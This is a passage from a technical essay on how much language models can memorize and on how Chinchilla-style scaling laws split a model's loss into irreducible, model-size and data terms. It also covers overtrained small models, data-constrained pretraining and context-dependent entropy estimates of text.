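All of this concerns learners that can fit their training data exactly. Large language models mostly can't. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network had 33 parameters for each training image. The smallest model in the original Llama 3 family, from 2024, had 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, according to Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* That is 1,875 tokens for each parameter, and they put contemporary language models in general at 100 or more. (Developers choose this ratio, partly to get models that are cheaper to run.)

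Comparing the number of tokens with the number of parameters is only a rough guide, because it ignores how much information a parameter can store. Morris and colleagues measured this by training models on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that every sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and there were no patterns to learn. A model's loss on a sequence gives the number of bits needed to encode it using the model, and 704 minus that number is the amount the model has stored. The total across all sequences rose as the dataset grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

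Most other estimates are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts after about 1,000 exposures to each fact in training, and half that after 100. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for small transformers trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.0 bits for an adapter, a small set of weights added to a pretrained model.

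Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained transformers on up to 49,920 random facts and found that the number they could memorize grew exponentially with the network's width. This seems to break the pattern, but width doesn't determine the size of the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary grew with the number of facts, and the table ended up with 99% of the parameters. Counting every parameter, the researchers got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger datasets, with signs of levelling off.

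At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama can store 28.8 billion bits, or 0.0019 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. If an average token carries just one bit that can't be predicted from the preceding text, the corpus contains about 520 times as much unpredictable information as the model can store. Even at 32 bits per parameter, the weights would hold only 32 gigabytes, or 0.017 bits per token, so they couldn't encode the whole corpus unless the text were almost perfectly predictable. At one unpredictable bit per token and 3.6 bits per parameter, a model can fit its corpus exactly only if the corpus has at most 3.6 tokens per model parameter.

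A model can still memorize particular passages and facts, and it may not need to see them often. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) shows that large transformers trained to memorize random sequences can learn a new one after seeing it once. But a model can't store everything, so Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, describe pretraining, the main stage of training on text, as lossy compression that keeps only what helps with prediction.

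Morris and colleagues trained models on samples of web text of different sizes. Loss on new text peaked when the information in the sample roughly matched the model's capacity, and fell quickly once the sample was larger. They suggest that a model that can no longer store examples one by one has to use what the examples have in common. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that this pattern, known as double descent, generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, and suggests that methods such as early stopping may explain its absence. A simpler reason may be that these studies use far more text than their models could store, so they never come near the peak.

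Repeating a small dataset brings a language model closer to an exact fit, and the overfitting that follows doesn't look benign. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) trained models of seven sizes, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. Loss on new web text was lowest after about four passes through the data and then rose, though it was still slightly lower after twelve passes than after one. On code, loss was clearly higher after twelve passes than after one. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), which studies models that fill in masked text instead of predicting the next token, found that larger models begin to overfit earlier. These results don't rule out a second descent in much larger models, but they show little sign of one at the sizes tested.

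Fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of chosen examples, differs because the model can store the whole set. A set of 10,000 examples with 500 tokens each contains 5 million tokens. Even at 5 bits per token, the 8-billion-parameter model could store it a thousand times over. As with the random labels, a perfect fit to the fine-tuning examples is therefore weak evidence about behaviour on other inputs.

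In pretraining, limited model capacity makes the loss more informative. A model that goes through its corpus once predicts each token before training on it, so its training loss is close to its loss on new text. Memorization can therefore explain little of the improvement as such models grow. The fall in loss is evidence that larger models predict the distribution better, which zero error on a training set cannot show.

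## How scaling laws split the loss

Premise 3 of the argument from scale is about only the part of a trained model's loss that comes from limited model size. Because the loss is a single number, researchers separate out that part by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting a formula to their losses. Most later work starts from the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). People often call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a language model the team trained to test their conclusions.

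### From an identity to a formula

The derivation compares three predictors, each of which takes the preceding text and gives a probability to every possible next token. The ideal predictor has the lowest expected loss of all functions. The best predictor is the one with the lowest expected loss among transformers with N parameters. The trained predictor is the transformer that training actually produces after one pass over D tokens. If L is the expected cross-entropy loss on new text, then

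L(trained) = L(ideal) + [L(best) − L(ideal)] + [L(trained) − L(best)].

For any learner, L(trained) = L(ideal) + [L(best) − L(ideal)] + [L(trained) − L(best)], because everything on the right except L(trained) cancels. L(ideal) is the irreducible loss, which statisticians call the Bayes risk. The difference between L(best) and L(ideal) is the approximation error. The difference between L(trained) and L(best) combines estimation error, since the model has seen only D tokens, with optimization error, since one pass takes too few steps to reach the best fit even to those tokens.

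To get something they could fit, Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that each difference follows a power law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

For a fixed architecture, the approximation error depends only on the number of parameters, N, by definition. The last difference, between the trained network's loss and the best loss possible for a network of its size, could also depend on N, because a bigger network might need more data to get near its own best. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" leaves N out of this term on the grounds that the convergence rate of this kind of training shouldn't depend on the number of parameters. Theory also suggests that α, the exponent for N, should be 1/2 for two-layer networks, and that β, the exponent for the amount of data, should be at most 1/2.

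They then fitted the formula to the final losses of over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion training tokens, and got

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Both exponents are well below 1/2, so the theory that suggested power laws didn't predict their values. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* describes the derivation as "informal and somewhat speculative", which seems fair. The identity is exact, but the power laws and the absence of N from the data term are guesses that need to be justified by how well they fit the data.

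### Gopher and Chinchilla

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. N^0.34 is about 7,800, so the model term is 406.4/7,800, or 0.052 nats per token. D^0.28 is about 1,635, so the data term is 0.251 nats per token. The data term therefore makes up almost five sixths of Gopher's reducible loss.

Chinchilla used about as much computation as Gopher but divided it differently, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its model term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163. The smaller model adds 0.031 nats to Gopher's predicted loss and the extra text subtracts 0.088, so the predicted loss falls from 1.993 to 1.937. In tests, Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of texts from many sources.

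If 0.083 nats is Chinchilla's approximation error, then the best transformer of that size assigns the actual next token about 8% less probability than the ideal predictor does, on a geometric average. But both calculations are extrapolations, because Chinchilla has over four times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, and Gopher has about 17 times as many.

### The 2024 refit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the losses from the colours of the points in a published chart, to a precision of about 0.01. The published constants fitted these losses badly, for two reasons. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original team had also averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding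 them up, and this made their optimizer stop too early. (The early stop explains some strangely narrow confidence intervals too. To justify them honestly, the team would have needed about 600,000 training runs.)

The refit is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The table gives the loss of both models under each set of constants, in nats per token. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

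| Constants | Model | E | Model term | Data term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Gopher | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Published | Chinchilla | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Original, unrounded | Gopher | 1.693 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Original, unrounded | Chinchilla | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Refit | Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Refit | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

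Chinchilla has a lower loss than Gopher under every version of the fit, and the model term barely changes between versions, which makes it easier to rely on. But the refit lowers Chinchilla's data term by about 0.09 nats and raises E by 0.13. As a result, the model term's share of Chinchilla's reducible loss rises from a third under the published constants to slightly more than half under the refit.

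Some conclusions depend on which constants are used. The published constants give an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens a loss of 1.690 + 0.251 = 1.941, since its model term is zero. That is worse than Chinchilla's 1.937, which would mean that no transformer of any size could match Chinchilla with that little text. With the unrounded constants, however, the infinite model's loss is 0.007 nats lower than Chinchilla's, and with the refit it is 0.025 lower. The refit also reduces the amount of text needed for a data term of 0.01 from 30 quadrillion tokens to about 350 trillion. At Chinchilla's scale, it lowers the best number of training tokens per parameter from about 70 to about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues actually used.

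*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice on dividing computation between parameters and data holds up under various changes to the analysis. This finding is little help in splitting the loss, because E is a constant added to every loss and so doesn't affect which division of computation gives the lowest one.

### When the model term is the approximation error

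If the formula holds for every N and D, the loss of a model with N parameters approaches E + A/N^α as D grows without limit. If E is the irreducible loss and unlimited training would find the best model of that size, then A/N^α is the approximation error.

For simple enough problems, one can prove that the loss splits this way. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) derives the loss of a model with d active parameters after k training steps. This loss has an irreducible part, an approximation error that depends only on d, and an optimization error that depends on both k and d. The approximation error corresponds to A/N^α, but its shape depends on the problem's spectrum (roughly, how fast the importance of successive parameters falls off) and isn't always a power law.

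For real networks, the doubtful condition is that unlimited training finds the best model. In the parity example, gradient descent stays near 0.693 nats at any feasible amount of data. A scaling law fitted to such runs would put all 0.693 nats into E, although both the irreducible loss and the approximation error are zero. If bigger networks were merely easier to train, the improvement would show up in the model term instead. Training failures are milder in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters using both Adam and AdamW, and AdamW gave better results. The choice of optimizer doesn't change what a network can represent, so approximation error can't account for that difference.

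The best model of a given size does at least as well as the trained one, so the approximation error can't exceed the trained model's reducible loss. For Chinchilla, this gives an upper bound of 0.25 nats under the published constants and 0.16 under the refit. The bound depends on E but not on how the loss divides between the model and data terms.

### What N leaves out

Parameter count also doesn't determine what a network can compute. Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, ran each input through the same network up to eight times in parallel, with a different learned prefix each time, and combined the predictions with learned weights. Each extra stream added about 0.2% to the parameter count. P streams lowered the loss as much as multiplying the parameter count by 1 + k ln P would, where k was 0.33 for general text and 0.39 for Python code. Eight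 streams were therefore equivalent to having 1.7 to 1.8 times as many parameters. With an exponent of 0.34, that would cut the model term by 16 to 18%.

So A and α describe a particular transformer design, and a different design with the same N can have a different approximation error. The terms are also easy to mix up in a fit. For example, Chen and colleagues trained every model on 42 billion tokens and fitted a formula with no data term. They call E the entropy of natural text, but it also includes any loss from limited data that is the same for all their models.

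### Model size and data interact

The Chinchilla law adds the model and data terms, which implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Besiroglu and colleagues found a hint that this is not always true when they had to leave out five models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were much higher than the formula predicts.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the assumption on two large grids of training runs. They estimated how the benefit of extra parameters changes with the amount of data, without assuming any formula. In an additive law it wouldn't change at all. They found instead that scaling both together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. They then fitted

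L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

which reduces to the Chinchilla law when k = 1. On the two grids, k came out between 0.31 and 0.45. For the largest runs in their own grid, well outside the range of the fit, the average prediction error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

The better, coupled formula divides the loss very differently from the additive one. For the largest model in that grid, with 4.9 billion parameters and hypothetically unlimited data, the additive fit gives a model term of about 0.25 and an E of 1.75. The coupled fit gives a model-limited part of about 0.8 and an E of 1.14. The totals are similar, at about 2.0 and 1.9, but the coupled fit's estimate of the approximation error is about three times as large. On the other grid, E fell from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the floor has vanished. None of their runs came close to levelling off, and they say that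 the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is a floor.

The interaction is weaker in the Chinchilla data, where k is about 0.77 and the two formulas predict about equally well. The training recipe may be part of the reason, since badly tuned runs can hide an interaction. Even so, Videau and colleagues estimate E for the Chinchilla runs at 1.91 with the additive formula and 1.85 with the coupled one. Besiroglu and colleagues had got 1.82 from the same reconstructed data with the additive formula, but they treated outliers and the largest runs differently. Published estimates of E from these experiments run from 1.69 to 1.91, a range of 0.22 nats, which is wider than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss in the refit.

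### Curves that fit equally well

The estimates of E vary this much because a lower floor with a slower decline looks almost the same as a higher floor with a faster one. Compare two curves for models with unlimited data:

1.817 + 482/N^0.348 and 1.740 + 177/N^0.289.

The curve on the left is the refit without its data term, and the curve on the right is made up. Between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, they never differ by more than about 0.01 nats, which is roughly the precision of the losses recovered from the chart. Yet the model term at 10 billion parameters is 0.16 on the left and 0.23 on the right, and at a trillion parameters it is 0.03 on the left and 0.06 on the right.

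Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied this problem on four real sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. For each set, they ran the standard fitting procedure, searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extrapolated the fits to 300 times the largest training run. The fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this disagreement comes from poor optimization, since the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the best possible. But better optimization doesn't eliminate it, because on synthetic data the estimates from two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

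All of these fits assume a power law plus a constant, and that choice also affects the answer. An earlier formula by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had no constant, so its loss went to zero with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed some curvature in their own results. They fitted straight lines on a logarithmic plot to the best loss for each amount of computation, and the slopes differed between the smallest, middle and largest runs. They left the curvature for future work.

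### A source with known complexity

Nobody can check a fitted split of the loss against the true split for human text, because nobody has the ideal predictor. Hong Jun Jeon and Benjamin Van Roy avoid this problem in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* by choosing an infinitely wide neural network as the source of the data.

Their full decomposition includes inferential error as well as irreducible loss, misspecification error and estimation error. Inferential error is the extra loss when the trained network's output differs from the best prediction possible from its weights. They have no theory of it and set it to zero. They define misspecification error by what training converges to, so for a real training method it could include optimization error that no amount of data removes. In a language model, A/N^α could at most measure misspecification error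 in this sense.

To bound the misspecification error, Jeon and Van Roy draw n hidden units at random from the infinite network and average their outputs, much as in Barron's theorem. The KL divergence from the source is then at most

3(K + 1)/n + 2dδ²,

where K is the source's complexity, d is the number of inputs, and δ is the error from rounding each unit's weights.

The bounds in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* can be worked out for a source with K = 100 and 10 inputs, and a million training examples. Widening the network from 3,000 to 30,000 units cuts the limit on misspecification error tenfold, but raises the limit on estimation error from 0.042 to 0.072 nats. Limited data costs the larger network more, which is the kind of interaction that Videau and colleagues measured and the Chinchilla law leaves out. (These are upper limits. The authors conjecture that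 they are close to the true errors, up to logarithmic factors, but haven't proved it.)

Text appears far harder to approximate than the toy source. With an exponent of 0.34, a language model would need about 870 times as many parameters to cut its model term tenfold.

Jeon and Van Roy made the source infinitely complex to match the way real models keep improving with size, so every finite network is misspecified here. Continued improvement is a reasonable argument for a source more complex than any model yet trained, but it can't show that the complexity is infinite.

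### Approaching zero

The model term follows a power law, so it approaches zero as the parameter count grows but never reaches it. Under the published constants, it is 0.1 nats at 41 billion parameters, 0.01 at 36 trillion and 0.001 at about 31 quadrillion. If the formula held at every scale, no finite transformer would be realizable, but for any tolerance above zero, a large enough one would be approximately realizable, as measured by average KL divergence on the training distribution.

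The fit doesn't test either half of that statement. A/N^α is positive for every N because A is positive, so the formula rules out exact realizability regardless of the data. It also guarantees that the model term goes to zero as N grows, because any approximation error that doesn't shrink with N ends up in E. If 0.05 nats of the loss came from text like the cup-shuffling example, which is predictable in principle but not in a single pass, the fitted curve would look the same and E would be 0.05 nats too high. The measured losses support a narrower version of premise 3, in which the part of the loss that depends on model size has kept falling over the sizes tried so far.

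## Compute-optimal and overtrained models

A developer with a fixed training budget can make the model larger or train it on more text, and this choice determines which term of the loss dominates. The split that gives the lowest loss makes the model and data terms roughly equal. But many models in use are much smaller than they would be under that split and have seen far more text, because small models are cheaper to run. In those models, the model term dominates.

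### Balancing the two terms

Training a transformer with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D. Making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less text. In the Chinchilla law, the larger size lowers the model term by α per cent, and the lost text raises the data term by β per cent. If one effect outweighs the other, the developer can reduce the loss by shifting the budget, so at the optimum they cancel out:

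α × model term = β × data term.

With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, 0.34 and 0.28, the model term is 0.82 times the data term. With the exponents from the 2024 refit it is 1.05 times. (The coupled formula of Videau and colleagues gives the same condition for the two terms inside its brackets, because raising their sum to a power doesn't move the minimum.)

By this test, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters were too many for its compute budget under the published constants, which put the optimum at 40 billion. Under the refitted constants, its size was close to optimal.

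If a developer keeps to the optimal split, a tenfold larger compute budget cuts both approximation error and the error from limited training by about 30%. Even if the hypothesis class contained the truth, about half of a compute-optimal model's reducible loss would remain.

### Small models with long training

Alibaba trained all its Qwen3 models on over 30 trillion tokens, then about 5 trillion more, then hundreds of billions more, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is about 4,500 tokens per parameter. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a model for users' devices with 300 million parameters and about 4.1 trillion training tokens. The table applies the Chinchilla law to models of these sizes and to the model that would have been optimal for the 8-billion-parameter model's training compute.

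| Parameters and tokens | Tokens per parameter | Model term | Data term | Model term's share | Share under the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 billion, 5.4 trillion | 103 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 45% | 66% |
| 8 billion, 36 trillion | 4,500 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 73% | 88% |
| 300 million, 4.1 trillion | 13,700 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 82% | 91% |

The constants come from another corpus and an older training recipe, so the values in nats aren't estimates for the real models. Only the ratio between the terms is informative, and it is rough.

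Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model had ten times as much text. Its reducible loss would fall from 0.24 to 0.21 nats, and unlimited text could bring it no lower than 0.17. If the law is right, more data can't remove a capacity limit. It follows that a model can be too small to catch up with a larger one. At the compute optimum, the total reducible loss is 2.2 times the model term, and a model with about a tenth as many parameters has a model term that large by itself. So it could never match the compute-optimal model, however long it trained. (With the refit the threshold is about a seventh.)

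Developers accept this limit because smaller models are cheaper to run. A model uses about 2N operations per token, so halving its size halves the computation for each token it processes. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer, until it reaches the same loss, saves 17% of the total computation. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives the same reason for overtraining, and notes that Meta used more training computation for Llama 3 70B than for Llama 2 70B, though the two models are the same size.

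Repeated sampling strengthens the case for small models. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same amount of computation for its attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters solved 49.9% of questions, while the best compute-optimal model, with 455 million parameters, solved 27.3%. The small model made about 27 attempts per question and the large one about two. A model can thus be more useful even when its individual predictions are less accurate. All the models in these experiments had fewer than a billion parameters.

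### How well the law holds for overtrained models

Most of the runs used to fit the Chinchilla law had fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so the last two rows of the table extrapolate far beyond the data. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest. Loss was still falling at the end of training, and they concluded that there was no evidence for a critical size below which a model can't match a larger model's loss by training on more data.

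That seems too strong, because a loss curve can be close to its limit while it is still falling. The Chinchilla law has such a critical size, but it also predicts a falling loss in these experiments. For 150 million parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, it gives a model term of 0.67 nats and a data term of 0.16, so model size already accounts for four fifths of the reducible loss. Doubling the text would still lower the loss by a visible 0.03 nats.

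In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) used small runs to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. Training that model took 300 times as much computation as all the runs used in the fit. They also found that when the number of tokens per parameter stays constant, the reducible loss falls at nearly the same rate whether that number is 20 or 640. This helps with forecasting, but the model grows along with the training text in these comparisons, so the result doesn't imply that a model of fixed size can keep improving at that rate.

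The fitted constants vary more than the law's forecasts. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the law only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, they got an α of 0.08 and an E of 0.17. With all their runs, α was 0.18 and E was 1.45. They found that fitting to the usual shorter runs overestimates the benefit of extra training text, and that no version fitted the longest runs of their smallest model well. For 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, their two fits give model terms of 1.16 and 0.56 nats, compared with 0.17 from the published Chinchilla constants. Under all four sets of constants (these two, the published ones and the refit), the model term is still between 2.6 and 7.6 times the data term. The conclusion that limited capacity adds more loss than limited data is therefore much more certain than any estimate of how many nats it adds.

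Even the ratio is hard to estimate if every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, k. The data term is then B/(kN)^β, and if α and β are equal, both terms fall as the same power of N, so the fit can determine only their sum. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that the problem persists when the exponents are close but not equal. Of the 24 published sets of runs they checked, 13 didn't vary tokens per parameter enough to meet their standard, but Hoffmann and colleagues' runs did.

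### Fine-tuning after overtraining

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure how well a model performs after developers modify it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did 2 to 3% worse on several benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about as well as one from 1.5 trillion tokens.

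To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Beyond some point, the growing damage outweighs the improvement in the base model. They didn't see the effect in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so those models were much less overtrained.

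*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes this damage to optimization, arguing that long training leaves the model at a point where the loss rises steeply as the weights change. It also considers whether capacity is the limit here too, since a small model may not have room for both its old knowledge and its new task, but the available remedies support the optimization explanation because they work without adding parameters. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), moving gradually from pretraining text to the new task, or mixing in some of the old text, reduced the damage. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, can produce a base model that has a higher loss but does better after fine-tuning.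 This matters for the argument from scale because developers fine-tune nearly every model that the public uses, and a small distance from the truth before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a small distance afterwards.

### When fresh text runs out

Overtraining requires new text, and the supply grows slowly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% and the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. They ask how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation.

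The standard recipe, which repeats the text and enlarges the model, soon overfitted. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was about 3.75 nats. Weight decay of up to 30 times the usual strength, tuned separately for each size, made the loss fall steadily as the models grew. With N in billions of parameters, the fitted curve was

0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43.

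According to this fit, a network of unlimited size would still have a loss of 3.43 nats. Part of this loss is reducible, because the same recipe does better with more text. Kim and colleagues' extrapolations to unlimited text level off between 1.89 and 1.96 nats, so about 1.5 nats of the infinite network's loss would come from having too little text. This is estimation error, whereas the reducible loss of an overtrained model is mostly approximation error.

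Some of that loss comes from the training method, though. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their outputs. Three 300-million-parameter models together beat the 3.43 limit, and the estimated limit for ever more and ever larger models was 3.17. Three averaged networks amount to one network of 900 million parameters with a particular internal structure. So a network of quite modest size can make better predictions than the fitted limit for ordinary training at any size, from the same text. Large networks can represent those predictions, but ordinary training doesn't find them, and that counts against premise 2. (Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, kept most of the gain in a single 300-million-parameter model.)

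Later work confirms how much the training recipe matters. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that strong weight decay cut the loss of a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens from 3.88 to 3.42. Hiding random parts of the input during training helped further, about as much as having 1.3 times the text. Like Videau and colleagues, they also found that a shortage of text hurts larger models more. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, showed that the loss from an earlier recipe for repeated text reaches a minimum of 3.35 nats at a modest amount of computation and then rises. By adjusting the settings with scale and adding ensembles, they reduced the loss to below 3.20 on the same 100 million tokens, and it kept falling with more computation. All these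 experiments used small models and tiny corpora.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, cover both regimes with one formula that counts distinct examples separately from total examples seen. Its undercapacity term depends on model size, its undertraining term depends on total examples, and its overfitting term grows with model size and shrinks with distinct examples. Bryant and Liu assume, rather than show, that only the undercapacity term remains with unlimited data and training, but their formula predicted held-out runs better than its competitors in 16 of 18 comparisons. It also implies that for a fixed corpus, the best achievable loss eventually rises with model size. Kim and colleagues saw no such rise once they retuned weight decay for each size. The two results are compatible because Bryant and Liu say that a fit applies only to one training recipe.

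### Better text and better models

Developers can also improve the text itself. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the gains from better models and better data by pairing public model recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with public corpora from the same years. The oldest corpus held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the newest were much larger and more carefully filtered. At 10¹⁹ operations, a small budget, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

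Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little, because much of it made larger training runs possible, an effect that a small experiment can't show. They also suspect that filtering helps small models most, because small models have little capacity to waste on poor text. The largest models may do better with more text of lower average quality, especially since, according to Patel and Han, frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained by the Chinchilla standard.

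The 12-fold gain also doesn't measure how much closer models came to the distribution they were trained to predict. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different corpora. Filtering changes the distribution a model learns to predict. If the filtered text is more like the benchmarks, scores can rise even when the model is no closer to its new target than it was to the old one.

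## What the irreducible loss is relative to

The lowest loss a predictor can reach depends on the text, the input it gets and how much it can compute. The constant E in a scaling law also depends on which models the researchers trained. The second half of premise 3, that the loss remaining once models are large enough is noise in the data, treats the irreducible loss as a property of the text alone.

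### What the predictor sees

A short calculation shows why the reducible part of the loss is the average KL divergence. Let x be everything the predictor sees, y what comes next, p(y|x) the true probability and q(y|x) the predictor's. For a given x, the expected loss is the sum over y of −p(y|x) ln q(y|x). Writing ln q as ln p − ln(p/q) breaks this sum in two, and averaging over x gives

loss of q = H(Y|X) + average KL(p‖q).

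H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about what comes next for someone who knows x and the true probabilities. The identity is exact for every predictor and every choice of x, but the choice of x affects how much of the loss counts as irreducible. The memory coin, for example, repeats its previous result nine times in ten. If the predictor sees the previous flip, the conditional entropy is 0.325 nats, and always predicting 50% adds 0.368 nats of reducible loss. If the predictor sees nothing, the conditional entropy is 0.693 nats, and always predicting 50% is optimal. The total loss is the same in both cases, but 0.368 nats of it count as reducible in the first and irreducible in the second.

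*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) shows more generally that regularities an observer misses look like randomness. One example is the Thue–Morse sequence, which grows from a single symbol by replacing every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10. It is deterministic, and a short program can compute any symbol from its position. But by their formula, an observer who sees only the last 10 symbols, at an unknown place in the sequence, has an average uncertainty of 0.17 bits about the next one. With 100 symbols the uncertainty is 0.010 bits, and with 1,000 it is 0.0013 bits.

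Language models also see only a limited window of text. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, define the irreducible part of the loss as the loss of the best predictor that sees only the last l tokens. They estimated it with well-trained models on several collections of text, and this loss fell as l grew, roughly as C₀ + C/l^γ. However, a longer window makes the best predictor harder to learn. When they trained a six-layer network on 200 to 750 million tokens, the loss for each amount of text rose once the window passed a best length, which was longer when there was more text.

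Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of English texts, and inferred from the results that uncertainty levels off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the game with four language models. On web text, the loss per character was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, though on poetry it seemed to level off. By counting characters, without a model, they also found weak correlations between characters thousands of positions apart. The web results are consistent with Wolfgang Hilberg's 1990 conjecture that the uncertainty per character eventually falls to zero, although the decline is much slower than shorter contexts had suggested. If Hilberg is right, the only irreducible loss per character in English comes from the finite context window.

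It is unclear why the decline continues for so long. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes it to the reader's remaining uncertainty about the text's effective grammar, which keeps shrinking as the reader sees more text.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) connects context length to the data term. The researchers trained models on simple machine-written stories and on Wikipedia articles, and estimated how fast the conditional entropy approaches its limit as the context length n grows. The excess over the limit fell as n^(−0.325) for the stories and n^(−0.265) for Wikipedia, so halving it takes about 8 and 14 times as much context, respectively. They argue that extra training text helps mainly by letting the model use a longer context, because weak long-range correlations can't be detected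 in a small sample. Doubling the usable context takes about 3.5 times as much text. From these statistics alone, they predicted that the reducible loss would fall with the amount of data D as D^(−0.185) for the stories and D^(−0.141) for Wikipedia, and their training runs matched these predictions. The usable contexts were only a few tens of tokens, so the theory is untested at the scale of current models.

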